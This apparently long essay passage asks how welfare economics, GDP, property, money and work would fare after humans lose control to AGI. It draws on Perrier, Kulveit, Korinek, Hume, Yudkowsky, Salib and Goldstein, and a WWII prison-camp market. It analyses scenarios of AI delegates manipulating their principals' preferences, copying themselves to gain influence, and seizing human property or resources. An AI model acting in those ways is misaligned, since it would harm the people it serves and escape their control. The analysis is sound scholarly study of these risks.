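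Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. If one person owns all the food and everyone else is starving, the outcome may still be Pareto efficient, because feeding the others would make the owner worse off.

### Choosing for someone else

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Perrier gives each non-human entity one of four statuses:

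- A tool does what its technology and its assigned task determine, and has no welfare of its own.
- A delegate makes choices for a principal, and only the principal's welfare counts.
- An agent counts because it functions as a self-directed decision-maker in the economy.
- A welfare subject counts for some other reason, such as being sentient, whether or not it makes any decisions.

Humans always count, but an AI system does not count merely because it is powerful or acts on its own. Perrier does not claim that any existing system is conscious.

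The gap between a delegate's objective and its principal's welfare is

*D* = *U*<sub>d</sub> − *W*

where *U*<sub>d</sub> is how highly the delegate's objective rates an option and *W* is how good the option is for the principal. Both must be on the same scale for the subtraction to mean anything. Suppose a delegate can buy one of two options, which cost the same and which the economy can supply equally easily:

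| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's welfare, *W* | 10 | 6 |
| Delegate's objective, *U*<sub>d</sub> | 4 | 9 |
| Divergence, *D* | −6 | 3 |

The delegate buys B. Supply equals demand, and nothing on offer was better by the delegate's objective. But the principal gets 6 instead of 10, and replacing B with A would have harmed no one whose welfare counts. An economist who looked only at the purchases would wrongly conclude that the customer was satisfied.

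Perrier proves that the loss can't be larger than the difference between the two divergences, which is 3 − (−6) = 9 here, so the limit is fairly loose. The principal loses only when the delegate's errors change which option it ranks first, so even a large divergence may do no harm. If the delegate rated both options 5 points too high, for example, it would still buy A.

Under the restated theorem, the market outcome is efficient if each delegate's preferences match its principal's, or if a charge makes it choose as if they did. In the example, any charge above 5 on option B would be enough. Perrier suggests audits and legal liability as practical ways to do this. The theorem also requires that nobody can manipulate people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation, and that buyers can verify what they are getting. If a condition fails, the outcome might still be efficient,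 but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Perrier accepts that these problems are not new, but argues that AI makes them far more common. Fund managers have always been tempted to trade too often with their clients' money, and economists have studied such problems for decades. If people lost all control, they would also lose the usual remedies. A client can sack or sue a fund manager, but people with no influence could not impose a charge on their delegates. AI systems might impose it on one another, but people would then be relying on the systems' goodwill.

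### When people count but choose nothing

Suppose that every delegate is perfect, so that *D* is zero everywhere, and that people never choose anything. The proof still holds if the other conditions are met. Economists can therefore call an outcome efficient for people even if no person chose it, as long as something chooses exactly as their welfare requires.

Babies are already in roughly this position. Their parents choose their food, and economists still care whether they eat well. Owners choose their dogs' food too, but in a standard study of the pet food market, only the owners' satisfaction counts. Perrier stipulates that humans always count, which puts people in the babies' position. AI systems that ran an economy would not have to adopt that stipulation. If they counted only themselves, their markets could be efficient by their own standard while people went hungry.

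Perfect delegates would also leave economists with less evidence of what people want. Economists learn this largely by watching what people choose, and someone whose delegate has made every choice for twenty years has left no such record. Economists could still ask the person or listen for complaints, but if the delegate slowly drifted away from what was good for that person, it might be hard for anyone to tell.

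People may also care about choosing for themselves. Perrier includes this in welfare, which depends on people's rights and institutions as well as their goods. A delegate that makes every choice then removes part of the welfare it is supposed to provide. In a companion paper on the Second Welfare Theorem, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Perrier calls a right "non-fungible" if no amount of goods could exactly make up for a change in it. The theorem gives conditions under which a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. Transfers of money alone cannot achieve an outcome that also requires a change in a non-fungible right.

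Even so, a world in which people have no say could count as efficient under the restated First Welfare Theorem. The theorem holds protected and assigned rights fixed when comparing outcomes, so if the institutions give people no say, the efficient outcome is only the best of those in which they have none. Perrier acknowledges that an outcome can be efficient under one set of institutions and worse than what another set would allow.

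### Hidden assumptions and narrow models

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued more broadly in February 2026 that most economic models of a world with AGI change a few numbers but keep assumptions that hold only in human economies, some so basic that nobody lists them. For example, economists treat profit as a means to human consumption because it eventually reaches owners and workers who spend it. If AI systems owned capital and had their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too.

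Kulveit also doubts that people's preferences would stay fixed. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants by threats or tricks, but often they only need to point out a consequence or offer something new. Adults dealing with far more capable AI systems might be in the child's position. Perrier's term for this would be a "manipulation externality", an unpriced and unregulated change that one party makes to another's preferences. Unlike factory smoke, which harms the laundry next door by the owner's own standards, manipulation changes the standards used to judge the harm. If the delegate in the example persuaded its principal to value A at 6 and B at 10, the loss of 4 would disappear from the calculation, even though the purchase was the same.

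People's wants have never been entirely their own. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that firms create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising. Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including their taste for music and literature, and that no single producer determines them. His reply was reasonable for ordinary advertising, but it would be much weaker if one group of AI systems supplied most of what people read, heard and bought. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect adults' minds somewhat as it protects children's, but economists could then no longer assume that adults are the best judges of their own interests.

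Copying and merging cause a different problem, because economic models depend on being able to count the participants. Suppose an AI system whose welfare counts makes a thousand copies of itself. Under the Pareto test, each copy can now block a change that harms it. If we add up welfare instead, the system's interests weigh a thousand times as much as before. And if a million copies always buy the same things, they are in effect one very large buyer, so economists can no longer safely assume that buyers take prices as given. Perrier concludes that comparing welfare before and after such changes requires a rule about who counts as the same agent. Kulveit raises similar doubts about secure property and the distinction between capital and labour.

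Kulveit illustrates how much such gaps could matter by imagining an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result. If the usual view is 60 per cent likely to be right about each one, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being right about all ten. This is too pessimistic as a general estimate, because it treats the ten as independent and ignores the chance that two errors cancel out. But it does show why a forecast that rests on many assumptions can be unlikely to be right even if each assumption is reasonable.

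Economists can reply that a narrow model is useful as long as they state its limits. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages may rise forever if the supply of sufficiently complex tasks is endless, and they tie other outcomes to other assumptions. Some predictions also hold regardless of who consumes. For example, output could grow explosively whether the extra goods went to people or to machines, although this would obviously be good for us only if they went to people.

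*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) also uses a narrow model to test one of the hidden assumptions. In the model, people own the firms and the electricity, and simply want to consume more. Each machine's software divides the machine's output between building new machines and supplying consumers. Occasionally a small error produces a machine that builds slightly more machines than it should, and such machines multiply faster than the rest.

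Buyers in the main version of the model see only a noisy signal of how each machine performs. If they could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for the faulty machines, which would die out. But smaller errors are harder to spot, and as errors get smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in multiplying, so small errors always spread. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing, even though people still own everything. The First Welfare Theorem fails in this economy because the price of a machine no longer reflects what it will do.

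Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on an economics blog, welcomed an earlier draft of Ely and Szentes's paper because "we finally have a model of some of these claims". It suggested allowing costs to rise as the machines multiply, which would slow them down, and giving people a wider choice of contracts with the machines. People who saw their consumption falling would probably ban the machines, but Ely and Szentes leave politics out, so their result is a poor forecast for a world where people still have influence. The omission would matter much less after a full loss of control.

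Kulveit accepts narrow models that are clearly marked as narrow and objects only to people presenting them as forecasts. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In slides for an economics conference, *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), Korinek divided the growth of AI's role into four stages: calculator, adviser, delegated agent and autonomous actor. He wrote that economics has "barely begun thinking" about the last two.

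### An economy that treats people and machines alike

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) had already sketched how such an economics might look. Standard theory treats people as agents who consume, supply labour and have preferences, and machines as objects that absorb investment, supply capital services and do what their technology determines. Korinek instead described both as using up resources to maintain themselves, improve and multiply, and as supplying services to production. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", as Korinek put it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, but the economic function is the same.

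In Korinek's notation, the resources that humans and machines absorb add up to total output:

*X*<sub>h</sub> + *X*<sub>m</sub> = *F*(*A*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub>, *A*<sub>m</sub>*L*<sub>m</sub>, *T*)

Here *h* stands for humans and *m* for machines. *L* is the services each supplies, *A* is how productive those services are, and *T* is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. If machines are unproductive, they compete with people for resources, but if they are productive enough, they help support more people. Who ends up with what depends on what each side starts with, how fast it accumulates more, and whether it can take things by cunning or force.

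The two sides of the equation can still balance if the human terms are set to zero. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". It would have scarcity, competition and prices, and an economist could predict that electricity would become more expensive if machines multiplied faster than power stations. The theory of choice would still apply, since Korinek's version of it requires only a description of behaviour that has the same mathematical form as preferences.

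Economic theory would no longer be automatically connected to anyone's welfare if it treated humans and machines symmetrically. In the standard theory, people consume because it does them good, and investment is a means to more consumption later. In the symmetrical version, food and electricity are both upkeep, and no term in the equation represents welfare. One could call an allocation efficient for the machines, but we would have no reason to care unless their satisfaction mattered, and Korinek notes that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious. Out of concern for people, Korinek proposes guaranteed subsistence incomes, property reserved for humans, and efforts to steer technology, but justifying these policies requires a concern for human welfare that the equation doesn't include.

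Even the theory of choice might need revising. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models behaved much like the consistent choosers in economics textbooks, but they also report work that casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. Perrier suggests that an advanced system might act on different preferences in different settings, so that no single ranking would explain all its choices. This is still a hypothesis, and people are not perfectly consistent either.

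### What would GDP measure?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces for final use, whether households or governments consume it, firms invest it, or foreigners buy it. Statisticians follow international rules on what to include. The United Nations (2025) adopted the latest version of these rules in March 2025.

These rules already allow for people who consume without choosing. The United Nations' draft chapter *Use of income accounts* separates spending on consumption from the consumption itself. When a government buys medicine and gives it to patients, the spending is the government's, because it pays and decides how much to provide, but the consumption is the patients'. Everyone in a community also consumes services such as national defence "without any action on their part". If an AI-run government fed and housed the whole population, statisticians could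 record it in the same way. GDP could still be high, and it would not show that people had stopped deciding.

It is harder to say what GDP would measure if no person consumed anything. Under the same rules, corporations other than central banks have no final consumption. When a company buys electricity, the accounts count it as used up in production. If an AI system owned a company and spent the profits on whatever it liked, the accounts would therefore not count that spending as final consumption. The remaining output would mostly be investment.

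In a simple version of Ely and Szentes's economy, *H* machines use all the available electricity, produce 4*H*/(1 + *H*) units of output over five years and then wear out. One machine produces 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most the economy can sustain. Three machines produce 3 units, all of which are needed to replace them. At constant prices, with each unit worth 1, moving from one machine to three raises GDP from 2 to 3 while human consumption falls from 1 to 0. Net domestic product, which subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out capital, also falls from 1 to 0, so it is a better warning than GDP. But if the stock of machines were still growing, net domestic product would be positive even with no human consumption.

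Statisticians might not count this output. The French statistics office, Insee, defines production in *Production (national accounts)* as activity under the control of an "institutional unit", such as a household or corporation, and excludes purely natural processes without human intervention or control. A similar European Union rule counts fish farming as production, but not the growth of unmanaged fish stocks in international waters. A factory that AI systems run through a registered company resembles the fish farm. If the company no longer existed and no human had any control over the factory, it would be more like the unmanaged fish stocks. The same machines could therefore add 3 to GDP or nothing, depending on a legal form that no longer affected what they did.

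GDP adds tea to steel by using the prices buyers pay, and it tells us something about living standards because people are among those buyers. Prices that machines paid one another would reflect what was scarce for machines. GDP could still be calculated from them, and AI systems might find it useful for planning. But it would lose most of its use for people, who could neither live on the output it measured nor act on the result.

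### Value without choice or price

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, instead defines value as the lasting difference something makes to people's and communities' ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and within social and environmental limits. Prices, profits and GDP remain useful but are only partial signals of this value, because a life-saving discovery may cost almost nothing to copy, and an app may profit from making people miserable when nobody has to pay for the harm.

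This definition handles several cases where the older ones fail. Under it, machines that make only machines have no value unless they eventually help someone. A want that a system planted in someone does not prove that satisfying it is good for them. Ruan treats the ability to make informed choices, to refuse, and to change one's aims as part of flourishing, so a population that AI systems kept healthy and amused could still score badly. Gains in comfort would not automatically make up for this, because Ruan sets minimum levels below which more of one good cannot compensate for the loss of another.

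People who had fully lost control might still keep some of what Ruan means by agency, since they could turn down a meal, leave a marriage or give up the violin. But they could not help govern the systems that shaped their choices, which Ruan also requires for agency. Preference-based economics might fail to capture this loss at all, especially if people had stopped minding it.

This leaves Ruan's theory with a harder question about who decides what flourishing is. Economists adopted preferences partly to avoid telling people how to live. Ruan answers that the people affected should help set the dimensions, weights and minimum levels, and should be able to challenge the results. The theory is still conceptual, with no formula or tested measurements, and it leaves open whether AI systems might one day count as well. After a full loss of control, people could still debate what makes a life go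 well and publish their conclusions, but nothing would oblige whatever ran the economy to take them into account.

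## Would there still be property and money?

Someone who owns a bicycle can ride it, lend it or sell it, and other people have to leave it alone. Money depends on other people too, because a banknote is worth having only if somebody will accept it in exchange for something else. After a full loss of control, ownership would also depend on whatever systems ran the world. An AI system might ignore a garden fence that a neighbour would respect. People could therefore have property rights that applied to one another but not to the systems.

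### When property would be useless

*Of Justice*, a section of Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), describes several imagined conditions in which justice would be pointless, to show that justice depends on its usefulness. By justice Hume mainly meant respect for property.

Hume thought that if nature gave everyone more than they could want, with no work and no risk of the supply failing, nobody would divide things into mine and yours, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. People already treat air this way. Where land is plentiful and water scarce, they may own the wells and leave the land open to all.

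An economy run by AI systems might make bread and clothes as plentiful as air, and owning them would then be pointless. But some things would stay scarce, such as a house next door to one's sister or a quiet beach, and people would still need a way to settle who got them. Hume, in arguing that abundance makes property useless, also assumed that the supply was certain. People who lived on what a system chose to give them would have no such assurance and might sensibly store food, though owning it would protect them from hungry neighbours but not from the system.

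Hume thought that extreme want suspends property as well. Survivors of a shipwreck grab a plank without asking who owned it, and people in a starving city take grain without the granary owners' consent. If AI systems left people with too little to live on, property would be useless even among neighbours.

Hume then imagined that goods were still scarce but people were perfectly kind. If everyone cared about a neighbour's happiness as much as their own, they would not need fences or contracts. Families come close to this, and Hume remarked that the law supposes enough friendship between husband and wife to abolish any division of their possessions. But under the English common law of his time, a wife's movable goods generally became her husband's, which left her with very little of her own.

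Losing control to AI systems would not make people kinder to one another, so they would still need property among themselves. Any new kindness would have to come from the systems, and it would go only from them to people. People who relied on it would be in something like the wife's position, well provided for while it lasted but with nothing to fall back on if it stopped.

Another of Hume's cases comes closest to a full loss of control. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people ought to treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures would have to hand over whatever people wanted. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. The passage applies almost unchanged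 if we put humans in the place of the creatures and AI systems in the place of the people.

Hume denied that the creatures could have property "exclusive of such arbitrary lords", meaning property that kept the lords out. His claim is compatible with two of the creatures agreeing whose blanket is whose. Their agreement would be useful as long as blankets were scarce and the lords didn't take them.

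### Equal strength or mutual dependence?

Many readers have found it repugnant that a creature loses its claim to justice by being weak. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, names the philosophers Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum among those who worry that Hume cannot explain what is wrong with oppression. If people owe justice only to those who can fight back, a tyrant who leaves his victims unable to do so no longer does them an injustice.

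Cruise thinks the critics underestimate Hume. On Cruise's reading, justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way people would approve of from the "General Point of View", Hume's term for a standpoint that sets aside one's own particular interests. From that standpoint, one could object to a convention that served only the strong. This seems a fairer theory, and under it an AI system that seized people's homes might well be acting unjustly. Their moral claim to the homes could survive the seizure, but they would still be homeless, and most of the argument about property after AI is about what would make others respect such claims.

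In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), the philosopher Annette Baier read the passage more charitably. She pointed out that the equality Hume required is an ability to make others feel one's resentment. Children don't make the laws, but they have rights under laws that adults agree on. In her view, Hume should have said at most that nobody can depend on the rules of the strong to protect the weak, though the strong may still choose to include them.

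Baier also argued that Hume was thinking mainly of women. Hume's earlier *Treatise* had listed scarcity and limited generosity as the conditions of justice, but not equal power. It had also described the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women, which raised the question of whether women could really be parties to such rules. In the *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that men, when united, are everywhere strong enough to keep women from owning property, and that in many nations they do. Yet women are "commonly able to break the confederacy" through their charm and social skill. Hume was too optimistic about how much women had won. Still, his explanation depends on men wanting something from women that they can't simply take, and on men failing to act as one, rather than on women becoming as strong as men.

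In the same section, he also imagined solitary beings, each able to survive and reproduce alone. Even if they were equal in strength, they would have no use for justice because they would not need one another. He added that justice comes to cover more people as families, and then whole societies, find it convenient to deal with each other.

In Hume's examples, respect for property is therefore better explained by mutual dependence than by equal strength. This wouldn't help people much if they lost control completely, since AI systems that didn't need them would have neither reason to respect their property. But AI systems might depend on one another and disagree, which could give them their own reasons to keep rules of property. Those rules might cover people as adults' laws cover children.

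### Would capital keep its value?

Recent arguments have focused more on shares than on personal belongings such as blankets. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect owners of capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, to gain enormously once AI can do all the work. They start from the fact that capital has so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise. They compare the rich to the owners of oases in a desert, who would ruin their own business if they dug until the desert became a swamp.

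If robots need no workers, an extra robot is still useful even when there are already many. In rich countries, capital's share of total income has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100 per cent with full automation.

Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure recorded for a country's income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and go higher if the rich saved more or invested better. Owning an ordinary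 house would help little, because a house doesn't make chips or electricity. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

Money might also buy more than it does now. A rich investor today can struggle to recruit an outstanding engineer who dislikes the project. If the engineer were an AI system for hire, the investor could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that all this follows from the essay's premises, but objects that the essay leaves several of them unstated. For the argument to hold, humans have to remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible decisions in a world of far more capable minds. Everyone also has to respect private claims forever, however large they become.

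The dispute is partly about a world in which shareholders could still tell their robots what to do, so the loss of control would be only partial. A full loss would split up the rights that ownership now combines. A shareholder today can receive dividends, sell the shares and vote on how the company is run. After a full loss, the dividends might still arrive and people could sell one another the right to receive them, but the votes would change nothing, which would make the shares something like a pension.

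Trammell and Patel give a reason to think that ownership without power would lose much of its point. They want governments to spread capital widely in order to spread "real power", and they say this is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Otherwise, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds equally. Ownership without power would only determine who received what, which a list of allowances could also do.

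They also point out that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if they are no longer needed for production. This is close to Hume's condition that the weak must be able to make their resentment felt. Mowshowitz sides with a reply from Jan Kulveit, whose doubts about economic models also cover property. Kulveit argues that the human share of useful capacity for violence would go to zero along with the human share of capital, so threats would stop working too.

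### Trade as protection

More basically, Kulveit objects that most economic models take secure property for granted. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company maintains. It has value because a powerful body can notice violations and is willing to act on them. Colonial and communist governments have cancelled millions of property rights. If people no longer controlled enforcement, their property rights would last only as long as the enforcer chose to honour them.

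One common reply is that AI systems would find it more profitable to trade with people than to rob them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that being rich wouldn't make Arnault send a stranger $77, and that collecting the Sun's energy likewise wouldn't make a superintelligence leave Earth its share of the light.

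Nor could people necessarily buy the light. Economists often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's example has two countries, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total without trade | 26 | 50 |
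| Total with trade | 25 | 45 |

In the last row, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

The arithmetic compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with taking Sylvania's land. If Freedonians could easily take the land and would get more from it than from trade, the principle gives them no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky notes that Native Americans' labour was not worth more to European settlers than the land, and that horses had no guarantee of earning their hay once there were cars. Copying weakens the case for trade further. Freedonia gains from trade because its workers have only so many hours, but an AI system that is short of workers may be able to start another copy of itself.

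The comparison with Arnault has a weakness. He doesn't send strangers $77, but he doesn't take $77 from them either, and the sunlight is already reaching Earth. If people have a right to it, a superintelligence that left it alone would be refraining from theft, not making a gift. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if nothing enforces such a right. He also assumes that the systems don't care about people. By his own figures, keeping everyone's bodies running would take 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so even slight concern for people might be enough for the systems to leave them that much.

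### Giving AI systems property of their own

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. They think trade could protect people if the law let AI systems take part in it.

The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

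A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each such bargain gives both sides 3, and they can go on making them for as long as neither attacks:

| Payoffs (humans, AI systems) | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
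|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | 3, 3 in every round |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, which is more than it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would then keep the peace out of self-interest, and that humans would also have good reason to honour AI systems' rights.

In the model, peace lasts only under several conditions. It is the best outcome for both sides, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Each side therefore has to trust the other to keep trading. Neither side must know which round will be the last, or it would attack just before the end. Both must also be very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and write that including it would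 generally only increase the number of rounds needed. But with their numbers, a trader who values each round 0.1 per cent less than the one before gets 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 from trading forever, and would do better to attack. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a round. The numbers are illustrative, but any version of the model will have a limit of this kind.

Most importantly, people must still have something to sell. AI systems might trade for land or minerals, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this trade would end once the resources had changed hands. After that, their argument depends on human labour staying valuable to AI systems, which they think is possible but not certain.

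They cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could generally still hurt one another. After a full loss of control, humans would be unable to threaten the systems, which could perhaps take everything without suffering much damage. The model is better suited to showing how people might avoid losing control than how they would fare afterwards.

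Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that humans could keep their property even if they were no longer useful. Alaska has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921, economic activity collapsed, and Lenin soon had to retreat. AI systems that owned property would have a similar reason not to help rob humans, even humans who only lived off their investments, because their own property could be taken next.

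Here Hume's mutual dependence holds among the AI systems, and people are included because excluding them would set a bad precedent. Assadi accepts that this would fail if one system outgrew all the others, since they could no longer threaten it. It would also fail if AI systems coordinated so well that they didn't need property rules, or if they all agreed to respect only the property of AI systems. Assadi considers these outcomes unlikely as long as AI develops gradually and mixes with human institutions.

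The most serious possibility seems to be a property rule that protects only AI systems, because humans have drawn lines like that many times. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to do the same at some point, seizing what humans own while respecting each other's holdings. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they had. Foreign merchants who had lent to the victims couldn't recover their money and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese traders. The seizures therefore caused the loss of trust that Assadi predicts, but the damage to trade didn't stop the Inquisition, which used the confiscated wealth to look for more victims.

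If Assadi is right, people could still hold some property rights against AI systems after a full loss of control. If AI systems honoured every property right people have today, people would still direct most of the world's factories and computers, so they would not have lost control. After a full loss, they could still keep homes, belongings and incomes too small to give them control over outcomes.

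### A market in a prison camp

People have kept property and money among themselves while having almost no power over the world around them. Richard Radford, a British economist, spent part of the Second World War in prison camps for officers in Italy and Germany. His paper *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945) describes camps of 1,200 to 2,500 men who produced almost nothing. Their captors supplied rations, and the Red Cross sent food parcels and usually 25 or 50 cigarettes per man each week. Everyone got roughly the same, apart from private parcels.

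The men began trading almost at once. Non-smokers swapped cigarettes for chocolate, and Sikhs who had been trading tinned beef for almost any other food learned to hold out for jam and margarine. One story told of a padre who went round an Italian camp with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes, and came back with a whole food parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes. Within about a month, the men were quoting all prices in cigarettes. They set up notice boards for offers and later a shop. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes, a pastel portrait 30, and washing one garment 2. A treacle ration might cost four cigarettes paid now or five paid next week, so the camp had a rate of interest too.

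When several hundred thousand cigarettes, which the men used as money, arrived within a fortnight, prices soared, then fell as the men smoked them. A rumour could have the same effect. One morning in March 1945, the men heard that parcels and cigarettes had come, and within ten minutes Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes, after failing to get three. By ten o'clock the rumour had been denied, and nobody would buy treacle even for two.

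The prisoners also tried paper money. In the summer of 1944 the camp's restaurant and shop issued the "Bully Mark", worth one cigarette and fully backed by food. In August, the supply of food parcels and cigarettes halved. The Bully Mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then lower, because holders could no longer exchange it for the foods they wanted. The shop eventually paid everyone in full, in cups of coffee or prunes. An attempt to fix prices failed at about the same time. Cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and parcels in February, and by April the market was in chaos.

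Radford's camp is good evidence that property and money can work among people who don't control their own supplies. The men knew what they owned, gave credit and argued about fair prices, and trade made them more comfortable. People who lived on allowances from AI systems could probably do the same, even if the systems ignored their trades. But the value of their money, like that of cigarettes in the camp, would depend on deliveries that somebody else decided, so their savings could lose value if those deliveries changed.

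The market ended on 12 April 1945 because American troops arrived and the men no longer had to live in the camp. Their trading had done nothing to bring the troops sooner. Radford joked that the coming "age of plenty" proved that economic organisation would be redundant with infinite means, much as Hume had supposed, but the men were going home to countries with rationing.

The British officers could keep their tins and notice boards because of a balance of power outside the camp, not because of their trading. Germany had signed the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, and Britain held German prisoners against whom it could have retaliated. By contrast, around three million Soviet prisoners died in German hands, many of them from hunger. People who had fully lost control would have no government still free to provide that balance.

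The officers in the camp weren't quite as helpless as Hume's creatures. A prisoner could visit another compound by giving a sentry a few cigarettes, and the soldier who drove the ration wagon traded a loaf of bread for a bar of chocolate. The prisoners could make these trades because the Red Cross sent them things that their guards wanted and couldn't easily get. If the AI systems supplied everything people owned, people would have no such goods to offer them.

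## Would there still be work?

The word "work" can mean a paid factor of production, a contribution that meets other people's needs, or purposeful effort. These usually go together, so one word has been enough. In the prison camp Radford described, for example, washing another prisoner's shirt earned a man two cigarettes, gave the other prisoner a clean shirt, and took some effort.

Effort, usefulness to others and pay do not always go together. A father who sits up all night with a sick child contributes a great deal and earns nothing. A mountaineer puts enormous effort into something nobody else needs. In some Victorian prisons, inmates had to turn a crank thousands of times a day, and all it did was push paddles through a box of sand. If AI systems could do everything that people now do for pay, such cases might become the norm.

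### Pay, contribution and effort

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* defines work as "the deliberate attempt to produce goods that others can enjoy or consume". This definition is closest to work as contribution. Slaves, volunteers and many carers work in this sense without pay. A farmer who can't sell his vegetables has also worked, because the definition requires only a deliberate attempt.

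The philosopher Raymond Geuss adds that work is necessary, for individuals and for whole societies. The encyclopedia questions this, because some workers make luxuries and some people are too rich to need a job. If machines met every need, no human work would be necessary in Geuss's sense. But someone who baked bread for the neighbours would still be working by the encyclopedia's definition, even if machines already supplied everyone with better bread.

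Machines can do work for us, but not leisure. The value of a baker's work is in the bread, so it makes little difference to the customer who or what baked it. But we can't have another person or a machine sunbathe for us, because the value of sunbathing depends on our doing it ourselves.

The political thinker Hannah Arendt divided human activity differently in *The Human Condition* (1958). She used "labour" for the activities that keep us alive, such as cooking and cleaning, which we have to start again as soon as we finish. "Work" meant making things that last, such as tables and houses. "Action" meant starting something new among other people, in speech or deeds, without knowing where it will lead. In a passage that On Work reproduces, she points out that the noun "labor" never refers to a finished product.

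According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Get Back to Laboring* (2020), Arendt found a "blessing" in how closely effort and satisfaction follow each other in labour. But she worried that people were becoming nothing but labourers. Automation would then leave them in what she called "a society of laborers without labor", deprived of the only activity they still knew.

In Arendt's terms, automation and loss of control would damage different activities. Automation would make labour such as cooking unnecessary, though people could still do it for pleasure, and they could still build tables and start political movements. A full loss of control might not stop anyone cooking or building tables, but people could no longer start anything that changed the direction of the wider world, so action would survive only among friends and neighbours.

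### Is an AI system a worker or a machine?

In economics textbooks, capital is things people make, own, trade and accumulate, such as tractors. Labour is the work people do, and nobody can own it. Kulveit argues that advanced AI would blur this distinction. A company can own and copy an AI system, much as it can buy more tractors, but the system also makes decisions, learns new tasks and has new ideas, as a worker does.

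The distinction between workers and capital was already unclear in slave economies, as Kulveit notes. A cotton planter in the American South bought slaves, mortgaged them and counted their children as an addition to his wealth, so they were capital in his accounts, but anyone who watched them in the fields would have called them workers. Draught horses are a milder case. They learn their routes, get tired and sometimes refuse to move, but people don't consider their feed a wage.

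Whether something counts as capital or labour depends partly on who keeps what it earns. If a company owns an AI system that does its accounts, the savings go to shareholders, and statisticians record them as income from capital. If the system owned itself and kept a fee for the same work, the fee would look more like a wage.

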